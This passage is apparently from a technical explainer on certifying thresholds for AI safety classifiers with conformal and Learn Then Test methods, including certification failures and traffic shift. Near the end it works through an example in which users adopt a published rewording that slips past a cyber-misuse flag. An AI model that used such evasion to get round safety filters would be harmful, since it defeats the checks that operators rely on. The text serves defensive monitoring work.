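To test several limits at once, Angelopoulos and colleagues give each setting the largest of its p-values. In the invented case, a pair of cutoffs passes only if its p-values for cyber misses, self-harm misses and wrongful blocks are all small. If the pair breaks even one limit, the p-value for that limit is rarely small, so the largest one is rarely small either.

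The number of settings grows quickly with the number of flags. With 50 cutoffs per flag, two flags have 2,500 combinations and 14 flags have about $6\times10^{23}$. Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing*, divide the held-out data in two. They use the first part to find settings on the Pareto front and rank them by how likely they are to pass. They then test the settings in that order on the second part and stop at the first failure. The guarantee still holds because the second part wasn't used for the ranking.

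Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues used Pareto Testing to speed up a language model on five text classification tasks, choosing among 6,480 settings. On the one task where they compared failure rates, settings chosen without the statistical correction broke the accuracy limit in more than the permitted 10% of trials, while settings chosen by Pareto Testing broke it in fewer than 10%. In another experiment, they limited both the average loss of accuracy and the loss in the worst class, which is close to setting a limit for every harm category.

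*Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (Messoudi and Mansar, 2026) applied Learn Then Test to safety and moderation scores, including Qwen3Guard's, and to document ranking. Simpler ways of choosing a threshold exceeded the risk target in roughly half of the settings, compared with 7.8% for Learn Then Test. The risk it controlled was the share of allowed texts that are harmful, which can be low for a rare harm even if the filter misses all of it. An operator with per-category targets would need to apply the method to the FNR instead.

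*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) uses similar tests to certify settings for generating text while a guard model supervises. The guard's own score defines the risk, so the certificate can't cover harm that the guard fails to detect.

### When no setting passes

These methods sometimes return no setting. This may be because no available setting meets the limits, or because some do but the sample is too small to confirm it. The search may also have left out the good settings or ranked a bad one first. A larger sample can distinguish the first two causes, because a setting that meets the limits will eventually pass, while the evidence against one that breaks a limit will grow.

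*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) describes a case where more test data can't help. If a model gets 24% of its answers wrong and the target error rate is 10%, any method that meets the target by withholding answers must withhold at least 15.6% of them. A model with a lower error rate would have a lower limit.

Coarse scores can also leave the operator without a cutoff close to the FPR they want. In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to score emails for phishing, and it used only ten different values. One cutoff caught 56% of the malicious emails at an FPR of 0.1%. The next caught 89%, but its FPR of 1.5% exceeded the 1% limit. Averaging three runs per email produced finer scores and a cutoff that caught 73% within the limit.

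The operator still needs a rule for what to do without a certificate. *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade in which a detector that needs little compute passes selected texts to a larger model. If no threshold can guarantee the safety target, the method returns no policy. Messoudi and Mansar block every input in that situation, which avoids misses but makes the service useless. *ShiftGuard* reports the error rate of an uncertified method as undefined, because zero would suggest that the method had accepted cases and made no errors.

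### When traffic changes or users adapt

The confidence level applies only to texts drawn from the same source as the test sample. Bista and colleagues set a threshold for a 1% FPR on legitimate emails from one collection and measured 2.1% on another. They note that the guaranteed maximum FPR can rise by as much as the total variation distance between the old and new traffic, which is the largest difference between the two in the probability of any set of texts. If that distance is five percentage points, a certified maximum of 1% rises to 6%.

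Kotte applied thresholds set on one dataset to another in 16 cases where the model's error rate on the new data was above the target. In 14 of them, the error rate among the selected answers also exceeded the target. Adjusting the threshold after each observed error didn't fix these cases at any of the seven adjustment speeds tested, although it worked well when the data changed gradually.

Users who want to avoid the flag can change the traffic deliberately. Suppose the cyber flag has a certified FNR limit of 10% and a true FNR of 8%. Someone then publishes a way of rewording requests that gets past the flag 90% of the time, and people use it in a tenth of cyber-misuse requests. If the flag still misses 8% of the rest, the FNR rises to $0.9 \times 8\% + 0.1 \times 90\% = 16.2\%$. The threshold and the FPR on harmless texts stay the same, so an operator who monitors only false alarms would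 not notice. To detect the change, the operator needs recent, labelled cyber-misuse requests, including ones that the flag missed.

A new version of the classifier also needs a new certificate, even if the traffic hasn't changed. Bista and colleagues advise freezing the updated model, scoring a fresh set of labelled examples and recalculating the threshold before deploying the model.
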